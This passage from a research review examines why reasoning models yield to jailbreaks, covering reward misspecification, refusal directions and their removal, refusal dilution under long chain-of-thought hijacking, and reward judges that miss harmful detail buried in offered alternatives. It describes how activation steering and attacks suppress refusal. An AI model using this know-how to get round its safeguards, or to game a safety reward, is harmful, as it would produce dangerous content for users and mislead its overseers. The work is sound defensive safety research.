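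Pathmanathan and Huang attribute unsafe replies to the student's original training. They compared each trained student's next-token probabilities with its probabilities before training. The two differed less on unsafe replies than on safe ones. This comparison is close to a measurement of implicit reward. If training had favoured the harmful replies, as in Case 2, the probabilities should have differed noticeably on them. A small difference fits Case 3 better, where training favours the safe reply but not by enough. However, the differences for safe and unsafe replies overlapped considerably, and Pathmanathan and Huang did not calculate ReGap.

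They also used the idea as a defence. For each prompt, they picked whichever of the eight replies had internal activations least like those of the original student. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% for students that had also been through reinforcement learning. Picking the reply that the student was most certain of raised the rates by 46% to 87%. The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training examples, supplied the reward and judged the final replies, so these results would not reveal its systematic errors.

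### Finer safety scores

A policy-aware judge can still give the wrong score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that a single safety score for a whole reply is too coarse, because a model can learn to raise the score without becoming safer. They use four scores instead:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}}+\alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}}+\alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

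The first covers whether the chain of thought assesses the request's safety, the second whether the chain and answer are both free of harmful content, the third whether they agree with each other, and the fourth whether the answer offers useful, safe advice. The $\alpha$ terms are weights. A second model writes notes for the judge on each prompt, including a list of harmful details to look for. The notes make errors less likely, but the judge may still miss a detail that they omit.

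Rewards for safe completion, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, carry a similar risk. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) found that a model trained to give partial, safe help can decline a request and still include harmful detail in the alternatives it offers.

OpenAI's reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.2, while a refusal with detailed alternatives scores 0.8 for helpfulness. If the alternatives contain something dangerous and the judge detects it, the reply scores 0 for safety and its reward is 0. If the judge misses it, the reply scores 1 for safety and its reward is 0.8, higher than the bare refusal's. That would be a wrong reward in the ordinary sense. It is not known whether GPT-5's judge made such mistakes in training,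 and the model could also have generalised badly from correct scores.

### Coverage, forgetting or compliance

Yong and Bach's results have at least three possible explanations. The first is that the original training data contained no examples of refusal. All 1,000 s1.1 problems call for a solution, so a habit of always working towards an answer fits every example. As in goal misgeneralization, training on these harmless problems doesn't teach the model where the habit should stop. Adding 50 examples that end in refusal shows it cases where the habit is wrong. This would explain why so few were enough for plain requests and why unfamiliar attacks still worked.

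The second explanation is forgetting. Yong and Bach reject simple forgetting because the models still recognised harmful requests, but this rules out only the loss of that ability. A model could keep the ability to recognise harmful requests, which may come largely from pretraining, and lose the tendency to refuse them, which comes from safety training. The general damage to s1.1-1.5B also fits forgetting.

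The third is a general shift towards compliance. The activation measurements support it most directly, since s1.1-7B's activations leaned towards helping before it began to reason. Ri and colleagues also found that thinking made three of four models comply more with both harmless and harmful prompts. Kini and colleagues' refusal counts seem to contradict this. They counted s1.1-7B as refusing 72% of simple ethical questions and 85% of questions about 2023 news, which the chat model mostly answered. Some of these refusals may be failures to answer in the required format. The smaller s1.1-1.5B was counted as refusing every short ethical question when the prompt had no examples, but none when it had five.

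The explanations overlap, and a piece of mathematics that Sun and colleagues use helps to relate them. Let $J_r$ measure how well a model reasons and $J_s$ how safe it is. A small training step of size $\eta$ that improves reasoning changes safety by approximately

$$\Delta J_s\approx \eta\,\nabla J_s\cdot\nabla J_r$$

The two gradients are the directions in which the weights would move to improve safety and reasoning. If they point partly in opposite directions, the product is negative and every step makes the model a little less safe, even though none of the training is about safety. An observer could describe the result as forgetting or as a shift towards compliance. Better coverage prevents the loss because safety examples add steps in the direction of $\nabla J_s$. Sun and colleagues use the formula to protect reasoning during safety training, by removing from each safety step the part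 that would harm reasoning.

### Omitted safety and wrong rewards

None of the three explanations needs a reward that ranks harmful replies above safe ones. Of Yong and Bach's nine models, five learned to reason only by imitating examples, a sixth combined imitation with reinforcement learning, and the training of a seventh is undocumented. The remaining two used reinforcement learning, but one of these, from Nvidia, started from a DeepSeek distilled model. Their training rewarded reasoning tasks such as mathematics and left safety out instead of scoring it wrongly. Since neither the answer nor the reasoning earned a safety score, these models can't be used to test Lin and colleagues' argument about answer-only rewards.

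Under ReGap, this drop in refusals would still count as misspecification. Suppose that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses a typical harmful request 95% of the time, that s1.1-7B refuses it 19.8% of the time, and that all refusals count as one reply and all harmful answers as another. The log-odds of refusing then fall from +2.9 to −1.4, so ReGap is −4.3 with the Qwen chat model as the reference. The negative value correctly reflects a shift toward harmful answers, but the extra training that caused the shift used 1,000 science problems and puzzles and no reward. A negative ReGap is therefore not evidence that a reward was wrong.

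These experiments support the part of Xie and colleagues' account that concerns missing prompts. Leaving safety out of a training stage can undo earlier safety training, and a few relevant examples can prevent this. The experiments give almost no support to misspecification in the strict sense, where the training reward itself ranks replies wrongly. The best evidence that this can happen is still Rando and Tramèr's work with reversed labels, which used chat models and planted triggers.

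### A direct test

A direct test would vary only the safety reward. Researchers could train four copies of one chat model by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. The copies would differ in how the training treats one topic, such as fraud. With a reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the training objective gives a target for ReGap, measured against the model before this training.

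| Copy | Fraud requests in training | Reward on them | Target ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | No target |
| 2 | Included | 1 for refusing, 0 for helping | +10 |
| 3 | Included | 1 or 0 at random | 0 |
| 4 | Included | 0 for refusing, 1 for helping | −10 |

Copy 1 reproduces the omission in Yong and Bach's models, and copy 3 represents extreme label noise. The researchers would then test all four copies on new fraud requests, with and without reasoning-based attacks, and on other harmful topics. If omission is enough to explain the loss of safety, copy 1 should become nearly as harmful on fraud as copy 4. If wrong scores have an additional effect, copy 4 should be clearly worse than copy 1, mainly on fraud. Retraining copy 4 from the start with corrected scores should then remove the difference.

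The researchers should train several versions of copy 4, each with a different share of the scores reversed, because Rando and Tramèr found that a language model can stay safe after training on a reward that is only slightly wrong. Each version needs more than one training run, since a single run may be unusual. The researchers should also count refusals of harmless questions about fraud, because a copy that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. If they scored the reasoning and the answer separately, as Sun and colleagues did, they could reverse just one of the two scores, which would also test Lin and colleagues' argument.

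Such an experiment could show that wrong rewards can cause reasoning-based jailbreaks. But only developers can determine whether wrong rewards cause the jailbreaks of released models, by checking successful attacks against the reward they used in training.

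## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can read the activations of any model whose weights are public, as Yong and Bach did with s1.1-7B. Their method resembles one from a 2024 study of chat models. Other researchers have since applied the 2024 method to jailbreaks that exploit reasoning.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The difference, $r$, is the refusal direction. The projection of an activation $h$ onto it is a single number:

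$$R = \frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of several thousand, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 3). The projections onto this direction are 5.2 for the harmful average, 0.2 for the harmless average, and 3.0 for a new request with activation (3, 1), which is about halfway between the two.

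In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activations linked to refusal. Removing the activations' component along that direction made the models answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers also studied a jailbreak that appends a string of odd characters to the request. The string suppressed the component along the refusal direction and drew the model's attention away from the request.

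A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or both, and Arditi and colleagues were unsure what theirs represented. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later researchers found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

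### Refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues used this method to study why Chain-of-Thought Hijacking works. They first checked that Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, has a refusal direction. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

Zhao and colleagues then measured the projection after different amounts of unrelated reasoning. Each prompt contained a puzzle followed by a request, and the model's reasoning about the puzzle ran to about 47,000 tokens. They cut tokens from the middle of this reasoning to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the projection weakened for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but smaller decline between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

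Zhao and colleagues call this "refusal dilution". In a language model, components called attention heads decide how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token text but only 0.1% of a 47,000-token one. If heads spread their attention evenly, the request's contribution would shrink in proportion. Real heads don't spread it evenly, so Zhao and colleagues measured it:

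$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\text{attention to the harmful request}}{\text{attention to the puzzle in the prompt}}$$

The ratio fell from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 at 4,000, the longest length measured. That drop of about 17% is modest for a fourfold increase in length. The ratio leaves out attention to the reasoning itself. It would have stayed the same if the reasoning had drawn attention from the request and the puzzle in equal proportion, so the fall reflects a shift between those two parts of the prompt. More direct evidence of dilution comes from ten successful jailbreaks, in which most of the attention went to the harmless reasoning as the model began its harmful answer.

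Zhao and colleagues also selected the 60 heads whose attention to the request fell most as the reasoning grew. Disabling six of these weakened the projection more than disabling six random heads did. The selected heads therefore help maintain the refusal signal, but this test did not measure whether the model then complied.

The main weakness is that the projection was measured at the end of the puzzle-solving, before the model had turned to the request. The refusal signal may be weak at that point only because the model isn't considering the request yet, and the signal might recover once it does. The behavioural results make a full recovery unlikely, since the attack usually succeeds and s1-32B complied more often after extended reasoning. But nobody has shown that keeping the signal strong during this attack would make the model refuse.

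### A sudden drop at the end

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations, then applied it at every token of the chain of thought. In several poorly defended models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning and begins the answer. Better-defended models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 thinking model, had little or no drop.

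Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Disabling about 3% of heads brought attack success rates below 10%, so these heads affect behaviour. The high scores before the drop are harder to interpret. The classifier was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary conversations that it answered, so midway through a chain it may detect a harmful topic instead of a tendency to refuse. If so, the models recognise the harm throughout but fail to act on it, much as Yong and Bach found.

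The two patterns can both be true. Yin and colleagues gave models harmful requests without a long puzzle, and found little sign of a cliff in the Qwen3 family, which includes the model Zhao and colleagues studied. Long unrelated reasoning may weaken a signal that would otherwise last until the answer, while other models lose the signal at the end even without such an attack.

### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

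A chat model has to begin either refusing or complying in its first words. A reasoning model could commit to one before, during or at the end of its chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tried to find that point by repeated sampling. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and added 500 more borderline ones for this test. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. StrongREJECT's judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, without seeing the reasoning.

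Answers should vary as much within one chain as across all five if the prompt alone determines the outcome, whereas answers within any one chain should agree if the chain determines it. The last two columns give the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Mean score | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread within one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
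| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the spread in every model, but some reduction would occur even if the chain had no influence. If one of 25 answers, five from each of five chains, complies by chance, the standard deviation across all the answers is about 0.2. Within chains, it is about 0.4 for the chain with the compliant answer and zero for the other four, which averages to less than 0.1. Such chance answers could explain part of the reduction in the first three models, but not the fall of more than 90% in GPT-OSS-20B.

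Individual prompts give clearer evidence. On one request about identity theft, two of the distilled Llama model's five chains led to full compliance every time and the other three led to refusal every time, so the chain determined the outcome. On many other prompts, a model always refused or always complied. Those results don't show when the outcome was decided, because five separate chains could all reach the same conclusion.

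Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes and looked for where in a chain the outcome became fixed. They kept the first sentence of a chain and sampled ten continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In the distilled Llama model, the first few sentences usually fixed the outcome, and often the first one alone did. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed gradually over the whole chain.

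Some of the decisive opening sentences were almost identical. For the identity-theft request, two openings restated the same question, but only one mentioned that another person was asking it. Over 15 continuations each, the opening that mentioned the other person averaged 0.00 and the one that didn't averaged 0.98. In the distilled Qwen model, the same two sentences scored 0.13 and 1.00. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so they may have picked up the same associations from it, though Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1 itself.

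For these prompts, the distilled model's later deliberation had little effect on the outcome. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that the first fifth of a chain usually determines the answer. It also suggests that results from distilled models may not apply to other models. GPT-OSS-20B went through deliberative alignment and reinforcement learning, whereas the distilled models were only trained to imitate examples. It is also larger, so the difference in training may not be the whole explanation.

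### Removing the direction from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two refusal directions for each of the four models, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the chain of thought. The two directions had little in common in any model, which suggests that refusal before and during reasoning depends partly on different signals.

Removing either direction made all four models comply more, but the effect was less reliable than in Arditi and colleagues' chat models. On 24 prompts that every model normally refused, the average score after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and direction. Removal also typically reduced performance on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models therefore seems harder to separate from general ability.

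This appears to conflict with the jump from 11% to 91% that Zhao and colleagues reported on Qwen3-14B. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested 487 held-out prompts, and classed a prompt as refused if its average score was below 0.4. By that measure, removing the reasoning-based direction cut refusals from 93.4% of prompts to 3.5% on GPT-OSS-20B, and from 60.0% to 7.5% on Qwen3-8B. These drops are comparable to Zhao and colleagues' result. The average scores on the 24 hardest prompts are lower because they also count vague answers, occasional refusals and chains that never finished.

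The teams also computed their directions by comparing different sets of prompts. Zhao and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction may include the model's recognition of harm as well as its tendency to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared refused prompts with answered ones, all of them harmful or borderline, so their direction should contain less of the harm signal. Removing a signal for harm could increase compliance more than removing a signal for refusal alone, since there would be less to trigger a refusal. Nobody has tested both directions on the same model with the same judge.

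In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. The effect depended on what they did with the chain of thought, so the text of the reasoning matters too.

| Chain of thought | Activations pushed? | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
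| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten while pushed | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten while pushed | No | 48% |

The intervention was much less effective with the original chain, which the model had written before refusing. When the model could write a new chain under the intervention, the success rate was close to Zhao and colleagues' 91%. The last row is the most informative for jailbreaks. The model's activations were not being altered when it wrote those answers, so text alone can produce much of the effect. An attack that changes only the reasoning could therefore work without directly suppressing the refusal signal at the prompt.

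The experiment did not include a run that removed the reasoning chain but left the activations alone, so some of the 70% could come from removing the reasoning. It also covers only one model, the same distilled Llama in which Yamaguchi and colleagues found that opening sentences had an unusually large influence.

### Shifts towards harmless prompts

Before researchers studied reasoning this way, they found that ordinary jailbreaks change how a model represents the prompt. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He et al., 2024) plotted the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on the two axes along which they varied most. It then measured where prompts from three attacks fell on the line between the two groups.

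On Llama 2 7B, unaltered harmful requests were 85.0 units from the centre of the harmless group. For an attack that searches for a string of characters to append, failed prompts averaged 72.6 units from the centre and successful ones 45.5. Successful prompts were also closer than failed ones for the other two attacks. On Llama 3 8B, however, the first attack's averages were 41.7 for failures and 39.4 for successes, so this distance could not have separated the two well. On Gemma 7B, one attack's successful prompts were farther from the harmless group than its failed ones, perhaps because that model barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

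The Michigan State team also tested whether the shift helps attacks succeed. When they modified the character-string attack to favour larger shifts, its success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26.2% to 62.3%, so the shift contributes to success. The model may represent a prompt as harmless either because the attack has disguised the harm or because it has removed some of it. An attack that rewrites requests in milder language can do both.

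These measurements come from the last token of the prompt, so they can miss a change that happens during reasoning. Studies also disagree about which layers matter. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025) found that the components affecting safety in three chat models were concentrated in layers 2 to 12 and made up 1% to 2% of neurons. In Qwen3-14B, by contrast, the refusal signal became pronounced only after about layer 15. Early layers may detect harm and later layers may turn the result into a refusal, but this is a guess, because the studies used different models and methods.

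### Refusal-escape directions

If an attack can move a prompt's representation while leaving the request intact, training might be able to close off that route. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical argument that closing it completely may conflict with answering harmless requests well. They define a refusal-escape direction as a small change to the input that moves the model from refusing towards answering without changing how harmful it takes the request to be:

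$$R_Y(X)=P_{\perp}\big(J(X)^{\top}\,Y\big)$$

$X$ is the prompt, written as numbers, and $Y$ is the direction in the model's final activations that leads from refusing to answering. $J(X)$ describes how those activations respond to small changes in the prompt, so $J(X)^{\top}Y$ is the change to the prompt that most rapidly moves the model towards answering. $P_{\perp}$ removes the part of that change that affects the model's interpretation of harm, leaving the escape direction. If $J(X)^{\top}Y$ is (3, 4) and only the first number affects the interpretation, the escape direction is (0, 4). An ideal model would have an escape direction of zero at every harmful request, because its refusals would depend only on harm.

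The theorem concerns the parts of the network that process both harmful and harmless prompts. These parts must compute one particular function on harmful prompts to eliminate every escape direction, and a particular function on harmless prompts to produce good answers. The proof assumes that all these functions are analytic, so their values on any small region determine their values on the whole connected region around it. If the two required functions differ, no single set of weights can satisfy both requirements.

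This result shows that the escape directions can't be removed entirely if the two functions differ, but Chen, Liu and Cao do not prove that the functions differ in real models. The result also leaves open whether the escape directions could be made so small that no realistic prompt could exploit them. The theory also assumes that a prompt can change continuously, while an attacker has to choose whole tokens.

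Their experiments used 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination of five models and five attacks. None of the attacks targets a chain of thought. Escape directions accounted for nearly all of the movement from refusal to answering, but measuring this required a separate estimate of the model's interpretation of harm, which is hard to obtain. They assumed that everything affecting refusal at the plain request was part of that interpretation, represented it as a single direction, and held that direction fixed as the prompt changed. Almost any later movement would then count as escape, so the result may follow largely from the assumption.

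### A rival explanation or the same failure

Xie and colleagues' account concerns what training taught the model, while these studies concern how the model computes its answer. The two can both be true of the same jailbreak. A simple model shows how they might connect. Suppose safety training does nothing except add a refusal signal $R$, which raises the log-odds of refusing in proportion to its strength, with $R$ measured from the level at which training makes no difference. The identity that links ReGap to the trained model's log-odds then gives

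$$\mathrm{ReGap}=kR$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. Let $k$ be 1 and the reference model's log-odds of refusing be −6. With a short chain of thought, a signal of 12 gives the trained model log-odds of +6, and it refuses. If long reasoning dilutes the signal to 3, the log-odds fall to −3 and the model complies. ReGap has fallen from 12 to 3 but is still positive.

So dilution alone produces Case 3, in which training favoured the safe reply by too little. It can lower ReGap to zero but not below, as in Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument. A clearly negative ReGap would require something else, such as training that made the model more likely to finish any task it had begun. Yong and Bach's results suggest that reasoning training can do this. Refusal dilution therefore gives more support to the looser version of Xie and colleagues' account, which counts gaps near zero as misspecification,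 than to the strict version.

A real alternative to the reward misspecification account would place the cause outside training. Attention might spread thin over long texts regardless of the training examples, or the escape directions might be an unavoidable result of the network's structure. In either case, more safety data would help little. The evidence so far is against such an explanation for at least one kind of failure. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1.7% of safety examples with the largest drops in the refusal signal, and got about the same improvement as from the whole safety dataset. No one appears to have run the equivalent test for dilution, which would involve training a model on harmful requests that follow long unrelated reasoning and checking whether the refusal signal survives at 47,000 tokens.

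Yamaguchi and colleagues' opening sentences fit the reward account better. If one phrasing leads to refusal and a near-copy leads to compliance, the model has learned to refuse after some wordings and not others, as incomplete coverage would produce. But the distilled models had no documented safety training of their own, so their pattern may come from the examples they imitated, with no reward involved.

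### Measuring the reward gap and the refusal signal together

No published study appears to have measured ReGap and the refusal signal on the same jailbreaks. The closest study is *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. It measures the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful reply, and compares this margin between models trained with and without a constraint based on refusal directions. If one model is treated as the reference, the difference between the two models' margins on the same replies is a ReGap. The same method could work on harmful prompts, with the model before safety training as the reference.

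Researchers could add the refusal projection to the test suggested for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which would track ReGap as the reasoning gets longer. They would put the same harmful request after increasing amounts of unrelated reasoning and measure the projection just as the model turns to the request. If the jailbreak begins to succeed as the reasoning grows, the possible results have different explanations:

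| Refusal projection | ReGap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls towards zero but stays positive | Dilution of a correct preference |
| Falls | Becomes clearly negative | Training favoured the harmful answer in this context |
| Falls | Stays the same | The text makes the harmful answer more natural for both models |
| Stays the same | Falls | The jailbreak works through something other than the refusal direction |

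The third result would be evidence against both accounts, because the jailbreak would have succeeded without changing what safety training contributed. It would also show that the projection depends on something other than safety training, such as how recently the text mentioned the request.

An intervention could then test the direction of causation. If researchers restored the projection to its short-reasoning level and both ReGap and refusals recovered, the model would have lost its preference for safe replies because the signal weakened. If refusals recovered only when researchers also replaced the chain of thought, the reasoning text would be causing part of the failure, as Yang, Meier and colleagues' results suggest.
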